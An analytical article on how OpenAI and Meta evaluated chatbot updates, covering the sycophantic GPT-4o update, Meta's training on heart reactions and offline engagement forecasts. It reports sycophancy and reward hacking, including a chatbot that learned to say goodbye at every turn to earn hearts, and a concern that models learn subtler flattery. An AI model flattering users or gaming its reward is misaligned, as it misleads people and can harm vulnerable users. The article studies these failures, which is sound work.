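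OpenAI would probably have found the fault before launch if it had measured sycophancy directly. It could have given both the old and new models the same fixed set of bad plans and false claims, then counted how many each model endorsed.

A longer A/B test with the same metrics might even have strengthened the case for launching HH, since the increase in daily return visits might have lasted. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o had a reputation for driving growth, with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could see whether its advantage would last, so this is not an established sign reversal like Facebook's removal of its clickbait penalties.

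The argument for longer tests is stronger for milder changes, and the version that OpenAI restored may be an example. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March update known as GG, one of those that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG had been the default for about a month without a comparable public outcry.

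In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were warning signs, but they were easy to mistake for praise. Someone in that state of mind would probably give ChatGPT's responses a thumbs-up and come back the next day. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some users were affected for weeks or months.

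These cases do not show that GG, or any other version, caused the harm. Reporters collected them without a comparison group, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI could have kept a holdout group on a version from before the spring updates and checked whether signs of distress were more common among users who got the updates.

Such a test would have to be large. After launching its next main model, GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company would need about 620,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one fifth, to 0.084%, at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI has enough users for this, but most other companies with assistants probably don't.

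Complaints can also push a company in the wrong direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and they felt as if they had lost a friend. The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the company retired it only in February 2026. One man told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. A company that relied on complaints would have withdrawn HH, left GG in place and hesitated to replace it with a safer model.

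A sycophancy test could also detect a mild change, but the company could not learn from it how much sycophancy is too much. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in 2026 that social media had made people happier and got the reply "I agree with part of that". When the journalist claimed the opposite in a new conversation, the reply began "Broadly, yes". Few people would complain about a difference this small, and it may do no harm. Researchers have to follow users over time to find out whether hundreds of such replies change how someone thinks or decides. They have begun to do this in trials of deliberately agreeable assistants.

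### What OpenAI promised

The two posts contain a long list of promised changes, and outsiders can check only some of them.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Partly. They can test the released model, but OpenAI decides which of its own results to publish. |
| Let problems with behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results are good | Only if OpenAI announces that it has held back an update. |
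| Give more weight to hands-on testing by staff | No. |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates | Yes, since the people taking part would know. They would not know how OpenAI used their feedback. |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Partly. OpenAI publishes some evaluations, but outsiders can't see inside its A/B tests. |
| Announce small updates too, with their known limitations | Yes. |
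| Let users choose between several default personalities | Yes. |
| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback | No. They would need to know how OpenAI measures it, over what period and with what weight. |

The last promise is the most relevant to long-run effects. It appears in the post of 29 April but not among the improvements listed on 2 May, which mostly concern better testing and closer attention to behaviour before launch.

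Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) that week doubted there was an easy fix. They thought that targeted measures might bring small improvements, but that fully solving the problem would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI was testing for sycophancy by the time it launched GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out a bad reply, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

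The A/B figures measure what the model did in real conversations instead of whether users liked it, which is the kind of measurement that was missing in April. But they are company figures that outsiders can't reproduce. They also compare the model with GPT-4o, whose recent updates Altman had called too sycophantic, so a large relative fall in sycophancy doesn't show that little remains.

*GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that reducing obvious sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term, but raises the concern that training against the visible form will teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. If developers use a sycophancy score both to train a model and to test it, the score could lose its value in the same way as the thumbs-up rate.

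OpenAI has also published tests of related behaviour. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared two versions of the default ChatGPT model, released seven weeks apart, on new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. The company said its work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

By 2026, some of these tests simulated long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user talked to the model about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance and responded to what the model had just written. OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. Such tests can reveal problems that emerge only after many exchanges.

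The same card describes a way to test a new model on realistic conversations before any user sees it. OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It used this method to estimate rates of deception and disallowed content, and warned that the estimates could be significantly biased. A company could measure sycophancy the same way. But the users' messages come from conversations with the old model, so the method can't show how people would write, or what they would come to believe, after months with the new one.

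Independent researchers have confirmed some of the progress. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly to stories and roleplay about suicide. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that Transluce found a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

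Most outside evaluators test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, but the same model may behave differently in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce, which was testing their models, special access to study these differences. Outsiders without such access can still use OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), an open set of tests that also covers everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships. All these tests examine a model's replies, so a good score is only indirect evidence that its users are doing well.

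The promise to announce small updates is easier to check, and OpenAI appears to have kept it at least partly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a safety document for an incremental change to ChatGPT, reports safety results at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. According to Tom's Guide, the October 2026 release notes for another update mentioned shorter answers and less "excessively flattering" language.

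The October update applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and those who were not logged in, while the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. These subscribers are not a suitable holdout group because they differ from free users in many ways, so comparing the two groups months later would not show what the update had done.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes a return visit as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

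Microsoft's researchers judged Bing by sessions per user for much the same reason. But HH reportedly did well on daily return visits, so the April update gives direct reason to doubt that this metric can distinguish a useful assistant from a flattering one.

In the same post, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured usefulness "over the long term". It did not describe the new measure, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a survey after several months, a record of whether people finished their tasks, or another retention metric.

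Daily use remained a company goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The target is compatible with OpenAI's public statement, which includes return visits, but it put pressure on staff to favour changes that raise the same kind of metric that HH raised.

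OpenAI has since argued, in *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), that business customers should judge AI by the work it completes and what that work costs, instead of by the number of active users. This measure is closer to a user outcome when the task is processing invoices, but it is little help in judging a conversation about whether to leave a partner.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software it already used for A/B tests. The price was $1.1 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig*. Software that assigns users to versions at random can in principle keep a group on an old model for six months as well as for a week. But OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) emphasised fast iteration and "tight feedback loops" and did not mention longer tests.

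More of OpenAI's internal results may come out through lawsuits. Digital Trends counts at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and in October 2026 Arizona's attorney general accused the company of hiding features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people using it. If these cases proceed, courts could order OpenAI to hand over its A/B results for HH and GG, including how long the tests ran and how return visits changed.

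## Meta's training on heart reactions

OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave to thumbs-up data in the update it withdrew, or how strongly users in the A/B test preferred that update. Meta has published the equivalent figures for an experiment on Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction, a short-term rating, as a stand-in for user satisfaction. They trained a model to predict heart reactions, then trained the chatbot to get more of them.

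Meta had a good reason to try training on heart reactions. Companies usually train assistants on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and whose preferences may differ from users'.

### Choosing the heart

Meta AI users can add a heart to a reply by pressing and holding it. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They wanted one that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to learn from and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

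To check the correlation, they compared new users' feedback on their first day with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with several measurements at once. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.)

| First-day feedback, per 10 percentage points more | Odds ratio for being active in days 8–14 |
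|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

If half of all new users come back in the second week, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to a return rate of 51.9%. All three results were statistically significant, but Han and colleagues give no margins of error, so it isn't clear that hearts really predict retention better than thumbs-up.

Ten percentage points is a large difference for hearts, because users give them to only about one message in a thousand. A new user who sends ten messages and hearts one reply has a share of 10%, while almost everyone else's share is zero. The regression therefore mostly compares the few people who used the heart on their first day with everyone else.

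These two groups probably differ in ways unrelated to the quality of the replies. The regression adjusted for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images, among other things. But some people send hearts to everyone they message, and they may also spend more time in Meta's apps. Others come to a chatbot for company, which gives them a reason both to heart a kind reply and to return next week. Someone who asks when the shops close has little reason to do either, even if the answer is good. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Because of this kind of bias, participants in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues preferred surrogates learned from experiments.

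Even without these differences between users, training could break the link between hearts and return visits, as it can for thumbs-up ratings. Giving a heart doesn't itself make a user return, so a company whose assistant gets more hearts without being more helpful shouldn't expect more return visits.

### Teaching a model to predict hearts

Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples. Each contained a chatbot reply, the user's message, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label showing whether the reply had received a heart. They raised the share of hearted replies to 10% of the set, about a hundred times their real share. They then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model on these examples to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.

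On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor scored a hearted reply higher than one without a heart about 85% of the time. Its scores showed little bias toward long replies, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people seldom heart a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety score to counteract it.

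A heart at the end of a long conversation might be a response to the last reply, to something earlier or to the user's own good mood. Han and colleagues examined part of this problem with public data in which annotators had compared two replies to the same prompt. They deleted one reply from each pair and trained a model on what was left, and its accuracy at ranking replies fell by only 3%. This is encouraging, but the annotators had seen both replies when they made their judgments, and a user who gives a heart hasn't seen an alternative reply.

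Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predicted probability of a heart for each version. This score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when Meta had tested each version on real users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong relationship. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to identify a new model that would earn fewer hearts and block it before any user saw it.

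None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. A predictor that ranks ordinary models well can still fail once training starts to exploit its mistakes, so the next experiment was a harder test.

### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score based on annotators' preferences and 0.3 to a safety score. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. During training, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one that scored best. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from the original.

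Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
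| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased heart reactions, as Meta intended. The average predicted score had risen by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both forecasts were higher than the actual gains but within the test's margins of error, so the predictor remained useful even after the chatbot had been trained to score well on it.

The evidence for the moderate version's gain is fairly weak. Meta randomised users, but Han and colleagues calculated significance as if every message were independent. One enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger. If this raised the variance of the difference by 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The aggressive version's gain would still be significant after an eightfold increase in variance.

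Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret, because the helpfulness model was built so that they correspond to the probability that annotators would prefer one reply to the other. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline on average, which means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time. These are rough conversions of averages, but they suggest a noticeable loss for the aggressive version and a small one for the moderate version.

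The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length stayed about the same. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept telling him to take care. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers wanted.

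Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version's rate of saying "bye" had nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One published comparison of the baseline and the moderate version includes a farewell in reply to a user's greeting.

The farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to receive a heart, the aggressive version's additional farewells would have raised the rate of heart reactions by only about 2%, but it rose by 28%. The warmer tone probably accounts for much of the rest. Farewells are easy to count, so they make a good warning sign, but removing them would leave most of the training's effect in place.

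Meta's users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The side effects of training on a rating may therefore depend on incidental facts about when people give it. OpenAI's HH version reportedly had the opposite problem and tried too often to keep conversations going.

### How much retention should the extra hearts bring?

Han and colleagues report two main results, a link between hearts and retention and a rise in hearts, but they do not combine them to estimate how many more users would return. The calculation below does so using only their figures.

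The baseline heart rate was about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase raises it to 0.128%. In a million messages, that is 280 more hearts. The increase is 0.028 percentage points, whereas the odds ratio of 1.08 is for an increase of 10 points. The predicted change in the odds of retention is therefore

1.08^(0.028 / 10) = 1.08^0.0028 ≈ 1.0002

or a rise of about 0.02%. If half of new users would have come back anyway, about 54 more in every million would now do so. At any other return rate, the number would be smaller. A company would need more than a billion users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

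This calculation makes several generous assumptions and a few neutral ones:

- The whole correlation between hearts and retention is causal.
- An extra heart earned through training means as much as an ordinary heart did before.
- The relationship in the regression holds for very small changes as well as large ones.
- The average new user's share of hearted replies on the first day rises by the same 0.028 points as the rate for all messages.

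The last assumption could be quite inaccurate, because a person who sends one message and hearts the reply has a share of 100%. But even if the average user's share rose ten times as much, the odds of retention would increase by only about 0.2%.

The regression may understate the link between satisfaction and retention, because hearts are a crude measure of satisfaction. Nearly all satisfied users leave none, which weakens the correlation between how many hearts a user leaves and whether they return. A 28% rise in hearts across a million messages might mean that people in general liked the chatbot more, including the many who never leave hearts. Retention could then have risen by much more than 0.02%.

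Retention could also have fallen. Everyone in the aggressive group got the more cheerful and less helpful chatbot, and more than 99.8% of its replies received no heart. Some people may have found the new tone tiresome or missed the follow-up questions, and a count of hearts would not capture this. The 0.02% is therefore not a good estimate of the new model's effect on retention, but it does show how little the regression can support the claim that a 28% rise in hearts is good for retention.

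### Predicting a surrogate and validating it

The correlation of 0.95 measures how accurately hearts can be predicted. Validating hearts as a surrogate requires separate evidence that changes which increase them also improve the long-run outcome. Similarly, a school might have a program that predicts almost perfectly from a lesson plan how many pupils will smile during the lesson, but the school still wouldn't know whether classes that smile more learn more.

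At Meta, the 0.95 figure links predicted hearts to actual hearts. Only the regression links hearts to retention, and it compares users rather than versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues don't report retention or any other user outcome for the three versions in the live test, so the 28% figure is also about hearts. In a later Meta paper, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate how easily a label can be learned from how well it matches the real goal. They warn that a label that is easy to learn but poorly matched to the goal gives "a precise score for the wrong construct".

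Meta had some of the data for a better check, because it had run an A/B test on each of the ten earlier versions and measured the change in heart reactions. If it had also recorded which users came back in the second week, Han and colleagues could have seen whether the versions that got more hearts also kept more users. Ten versions would have been too few to settle the question, and small effects on retention would have been hard to detect. But the comparison would have given Meta evidence about what happens when it changes the model, which it needs when deciding whether to launch a new version.

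Meta's researchers warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's replies. That difficulty makes a rating like the heart attractive, but it also means that success with hearts is no reason to expect success with retention.

### Meta's defence and what came after

Han and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe hearts as only a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They never trained on hearts alone, and they favour the moderate version, which lost little helpfulness. They also advise using the heart score to approve new models only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because by itself it mainly captures positive tone. To stop the repeated farewells, they suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high.

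This is a reasonable defence of using the method to adjust a chatbot's tone. If users like a slightly warmer assistant and its answers are nearly as good, a company doesn't need evidence from six months later to justify a small change. But Han and colleagues also call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", and say that their correlation with long-term retention justifies using them as the primary reward signal. Activity in the second week is not very long-term, and the correlation is too weak to support that conclusion.

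Adding other objectives protects only what those objectives measure. The helpfulness model was trained on general conversation, instruction following and reasoning tasks, and the safety model was trained on prompts with harmful intent. Neither seems likely to detect when a chatbot makes a lonely person more dependent on it or takes a man's side in every quarrel with his wife. The gains in hearts were largest in the kinds of conversation where this might happen.

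Another team at Meta was later more sceptical of training on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built predictors for hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that such predictors are "unsuitable for direct optimization" through reinforcement learning.

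Their reasons fit what happened with the hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also gave the thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the clarifying questions before it, so the predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions. Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive reactions than others, so a predictor could score well by recognising the topic instead of judging the reply. Predictors also gave too much weight to how happy the user had sounded earlier in the conversation.

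Nie and colleagues ended up using only the thumbs-up and continuation predictors, and only to help choose example replies for the model to learn from. Their main reward signal came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies.

That signal could also fail. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of a reward model's comparisons on real users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far. This threshold is a useful safeguard against over-optimising a reward model, but the live tests lasted seven days, so they can't show whether the successful versions were good for users over months.

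Using retention as the target would solve only part of the problem. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, on a mix of 26 signals of user behaviour. Retention rose in a live A/B test, a result the heart study did not report. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only when the user agreed with it achieved 95% of the full mix's gain in predicted retention. When the researchers rewarded signals of a good relationship, such as agreement and appreciation, simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in signs of distress to users disclosing less, not to their feeling better.

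## Meta's offline prediction of engagement experiments

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions and used the same measure to evaluate it. Li and colleagues, also at Meta, used an engagement predictor only to choose which new versions of an assistant to A/B test. Each test took seven days, and teams had more candidates than they could test. The researchers asked whether a score computed before any user had seen a new version would agree with the result of its later A/B test.

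### How the score works

Li and colleagues set out three links that must hold if such a score is to predict an experiment:

- The behaviour that the classifier learns to predict (its training label) must match the outcome that the company measures.
- The classifier must respond to real differences between the replies of new versions, including kinds of reply it never saw in training.
- The test conversations, and the way the company averages and rescales the scores, must preserve the differences that an A/B test would find between groups of users.

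The order matters because better test conversations can't rescue a classifier that learned to predict the wrong thing.

The classifier is a language model trained on logged conversations to predict, yes or no, whether a user would start a new session within six hours of finishing the last one. To score a new version, Meta has it write the next reply in each of 4,832 fixed conversations, and the classifier estimates the chance of a return after each reply. The raw score is the average estimate for the new version minus the average for the current one.

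The researchers had another language model choose where to cut each conversation by looking for the turn at which a strong and a weak assistant would differ most. A request that needs planning or the repair of a misunderstanding is a good choice, unlike a greeting. This model read each conversation to the end, so it may favour turns whose importance is obvious only in hindsight.

A calibration step converts the raw score into a forecast of the change in engagement over seven days:

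forecast = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

The four z values are known before the experiment. They include the raw score and whether the new model's "capability tier" is above, below or equal to the current model's. The β weights come from earlier experiments, and d adjusts for the length of the test. The researchers chose this formula from 32 candidates and froze it so that later results could not influence it. They have not published the weights.

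### Scoring the forecasts

Li and colleagues scored decisions instead of the size of the error, because a forecast close to zero may be accurate but useless to a team deciding what to test. They used the confidence interval from each A/B test and a similar interval around each forecast. A forecast interval entirely above zero counts as a call that the new version will raise engagement, and one entirely below zero counts as a call that it will lower engagement. If the interval includes zero, the evaluator makes no call.

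A call is correct when the A/B test finds a significant effect in the same direction. It is a wrong-direction call when the test finds a significant effect in the opposite direction. In a milder error, the evaluator makes a call but the test finds no significant effect.

Precision is the share of calls that are correct, and recall is the share of significant A/B results that the evaluator called correctly. F1 combines the two:

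F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant A/B results)

In the main test, the evaluator predicted 75 effects, and the A/B tests found 68 significant ones. Fifty-eight predictions were correct, for an F1 score of 116/143, or 81.1%. For the other 17, the A/B tests found no significant effect in either direction.

The forecast's interval is too narrow because it accounts for chance in which conversations were in the test set, but not for randomness in the replies or errors in the formula. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem with surrogate indices on platforms. The estimates can look precise but be biased, and the method can lose credibility when someone discovers the bias.

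### The results

The study covers 489 comparisons between a new version and a current one, from 27 experiments. Of these, 286 overlap with the data used to develop the formula, so they are weak evidence that it works. The other 203 come from experiments that ran after the freeze, in a first batch of 90 and a second of 113.

| Comparisons after the freeze | Number | Raw score: F1 | Raw score: wrong direction | Full formula: F1 | Full formula: wrong direction |
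|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 90 | 0% | 22 | 77.2% | 0 |
| Second batch | 113 | 34.3% | 31 | 81.1% | 0 |
| Second batch, different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 31 | 97.1% | 0 |
| Second batch, same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 0 | 66.7% | 0 |

On the 286 older comparisons, the raw score had an F1 of 75.8%, with only eight calls in the wrong direction, but in the first new batch none of its 32 calls were correct. A company that had checked the score only on the older experiments might well have trusted it.

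The older data had contained a small warning. In the eight between-tier comparisons where the classifier most favoured the new model, it made seven predictions, and six were in the wrong direction. The new experiments contained many more comparisons of this kind, with even higher scores. Nie and colleagues had found a similar case, in which a very high win rate on their reward model went with lower engagement.

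The formula recovered because of the tier label. In the first batch, the formula predicted the right direction in all 22 comparisons between models of different tiers. The tier label alone would also have got all 22 right, and without it the formula would have got them all wrong. The classifier contributed more on an older set of 84 comparisons, where F1 was 63.9% with the classifier alone, 48.2% with the tier label alone and 87.3% with the full formula.

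The 22 correct directions are also less impressive than they sound, because all 22 new models lowered engagement and guessing "worse" every time would have been just as accurate. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a similar problem with software that predicts which of two web pages will win an A/B test. The changed page usually wins in published collections of tests, so the paper estimates that a program that always picks it would be right about 75–85% of the time but wouldn't help anyone make a decision.

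### Models of the same tier

Meta wanted to use the evaluator to choose among training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and among system prompts. Both tasks mostly involve comparing models of the same tier. In same-tier comparisons, the full formula beat the raw score by 3.7 points, but this advantage ranged from 0 to 11.1 points when the researchers repeatedly resampled whole experiments. They conclude that they haven't established any improvement.

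The two batches together contain 146 same-tier comparisons. The evaluator made 54 calls, and the A/B tests confirmed 25 (46%). None of the other calls was in the wrong direction, and some may have been right, since an A/B test can miss a small effect. The evaluator is therefore a reasonable aid for deciding what to test first, but the A/B tests would have supported fewer than half of its calls as launch decisions.

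Testing an update that changes an assistant's tone would probably also involve a same-tier comparison, so the 81.1% figure overstates how well Meta could have forecast engagement with an update like OpenAI's HH.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints carries a further risk. That checkpoint is more likely than the others to have a score inflated by classifier error, even if nobody trained the model on the score. A stronger form of the same pressure led the chatbot trained on hearts to say goodbye.

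### Checks and caveats

Li and colleagues varied several of their choices, mostly using the older set of 286 comparisons. Using 90% or 99% confidence intervals for the A/B tests instead of 95% changed F1 by less than two points. Three-day and seven-day results fell into the same category (better, worse or unclear) in 87.8% of comparisons, and no effect that was significant at both points changed sign. When they used the raw score to predict a direction in every comparison, however uncertain, the number of wrong-direction predictions rose from eight to 18.

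They also compared the evaluator with five others used on the same programme, which included language models acting as judges and rule-based checks. On 157 shared comparisons, the evaluator's calibrated score had an F1 of 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of the other five. Its raw score also beat that evaluator's, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

The 113 comparisons carry less information than 113 separate experiments would. They come from eight experiments, five of which supply 110 of them, and comparisons within an experiment can share a control group. Leaving out one experiment at a time moved F1 between 75.0% and 89.3%. If each experiment counts equally, the average F1 falls to 63.0%, partly because two experiments with a single comparison each scored zero. (In one of those two, the evaluator made no call and the A/B test found nothing, so it had made no mistake.)

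The forecasts were all made before the experiments, but the researchers assembled the results after the outcomes were known and had not fixed the analysis plan or the split by tier in advance. They also had data only on versions that went on to an A/B test, so they could not tell whether the evaluator would have rejected good versions that never got that far. They did not check whether the evaluator works equally well across languages or groups of users.

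### When users change their questions

Users adapt to the assistant in every A/B test, but fixed conversations leave this out. Hannah Li, who was not part of Meta's team, shows mathematically in *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) that this adaptation can reverse the ranking of two models.

In her example, 100 people ask each of two models to draft a routine email, and a draft counts as a success if the user copies it. Both models succeed 90% of the time. But the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to come back with harder requests, such as a message about a sensitive problem at work. On hard requests the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 hard ones, and the new model gets the reverse:

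old model: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 90 = 83.3%

new model: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90 = 72.2%

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of task, yet it looks 11.1 points worse in the second round and about 5.6 points worse over the whole A/B test. If it had faced the old model's requests in the second round, it would have scored 87.8%, which is 4.4 points better than the old model. The change in what people asked for then cost it 15.6 points. In general,

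difference in the A/B test = difference on the same requests + effect of the change in requests

The two methods can therefore disagree even with unlimited data. Hannah Li shows that they must rank the models the same way when the difference between the models on the same requests is large enough compared with the shift in what users ask and how unevenly the new model performs. Two versions of similar ability may not meet that condition. The methods' results may also move further apart over months, as people learn what the new model can do and the old conversations become less typical of what they ask.

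Meta's team tried to account for some of this by having a simulated user continue the conversations. With 1,000 conversations, three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9% on the 130 comparisons used to design the test. Eight turns raised it to 76.2%. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, the gain from three turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so it may have been due to chance.

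### From a return visit to a benefit

Meta's study checks a proxy against randomised experiments, as participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop advised, but the experiments lasted only seven days. The evaluator therefore predicts only early data. A company must still use that data to forecast the next six months, which is the standard problem for platforms.

If a company wants the score to tell it whether an update is good for people, it has to rely on a longer chain:

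return within six hours → engagement over seven days → use over months → benefit to the user

A chain of strong correlations doesn't guarantee that the first variable predicts the last. If A and B have correlation r₁, and B and C have correlation r₂, both positive, then A and C are guaranteed to be positively correlated only when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. If both correlations are 0.7, the sum of their squares is 0.98, so A and C could be slightly negatively correlated. The company therefore has to test the whole chain, or at least know why each step holds.

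Meta's study doesn't separately test whether a six-hour return predicts seven-day engagement, because its results also depend on the classifier, the conversations and the tier label. The raw score may have failed because the six-hour return was a poor predictor of engagement over the week, or because the classifier misjudged replies from an unfamiliar kind of model. The published results can't separate these explanations.

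The study doesn't test whether a week's engagement predicts months of use. Experience with feeds suggests that an effect seen in a week will usually have the same direction over months, with changes in quality as the main exception. Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests also include too many heavy users. Someone who opens an assistant once a month will often be missing from a seven-day test, and an update could affect them differently.

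An older study, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), followed users for longer. It tested chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters on Chai Research's companionship app. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and a small reward model picked the one to show. The researchers trained three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

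| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three versions raised both conversation length and retention, and the gains in retention grew over the month. But the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points, so its gap from the other two is probably real, while the gap between those two may be due to chance. Chai normally ran the 30-day test only on versions that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, it could have rejected the version with a 24.7% gain in retention because its conversations were only 3.6% longer.

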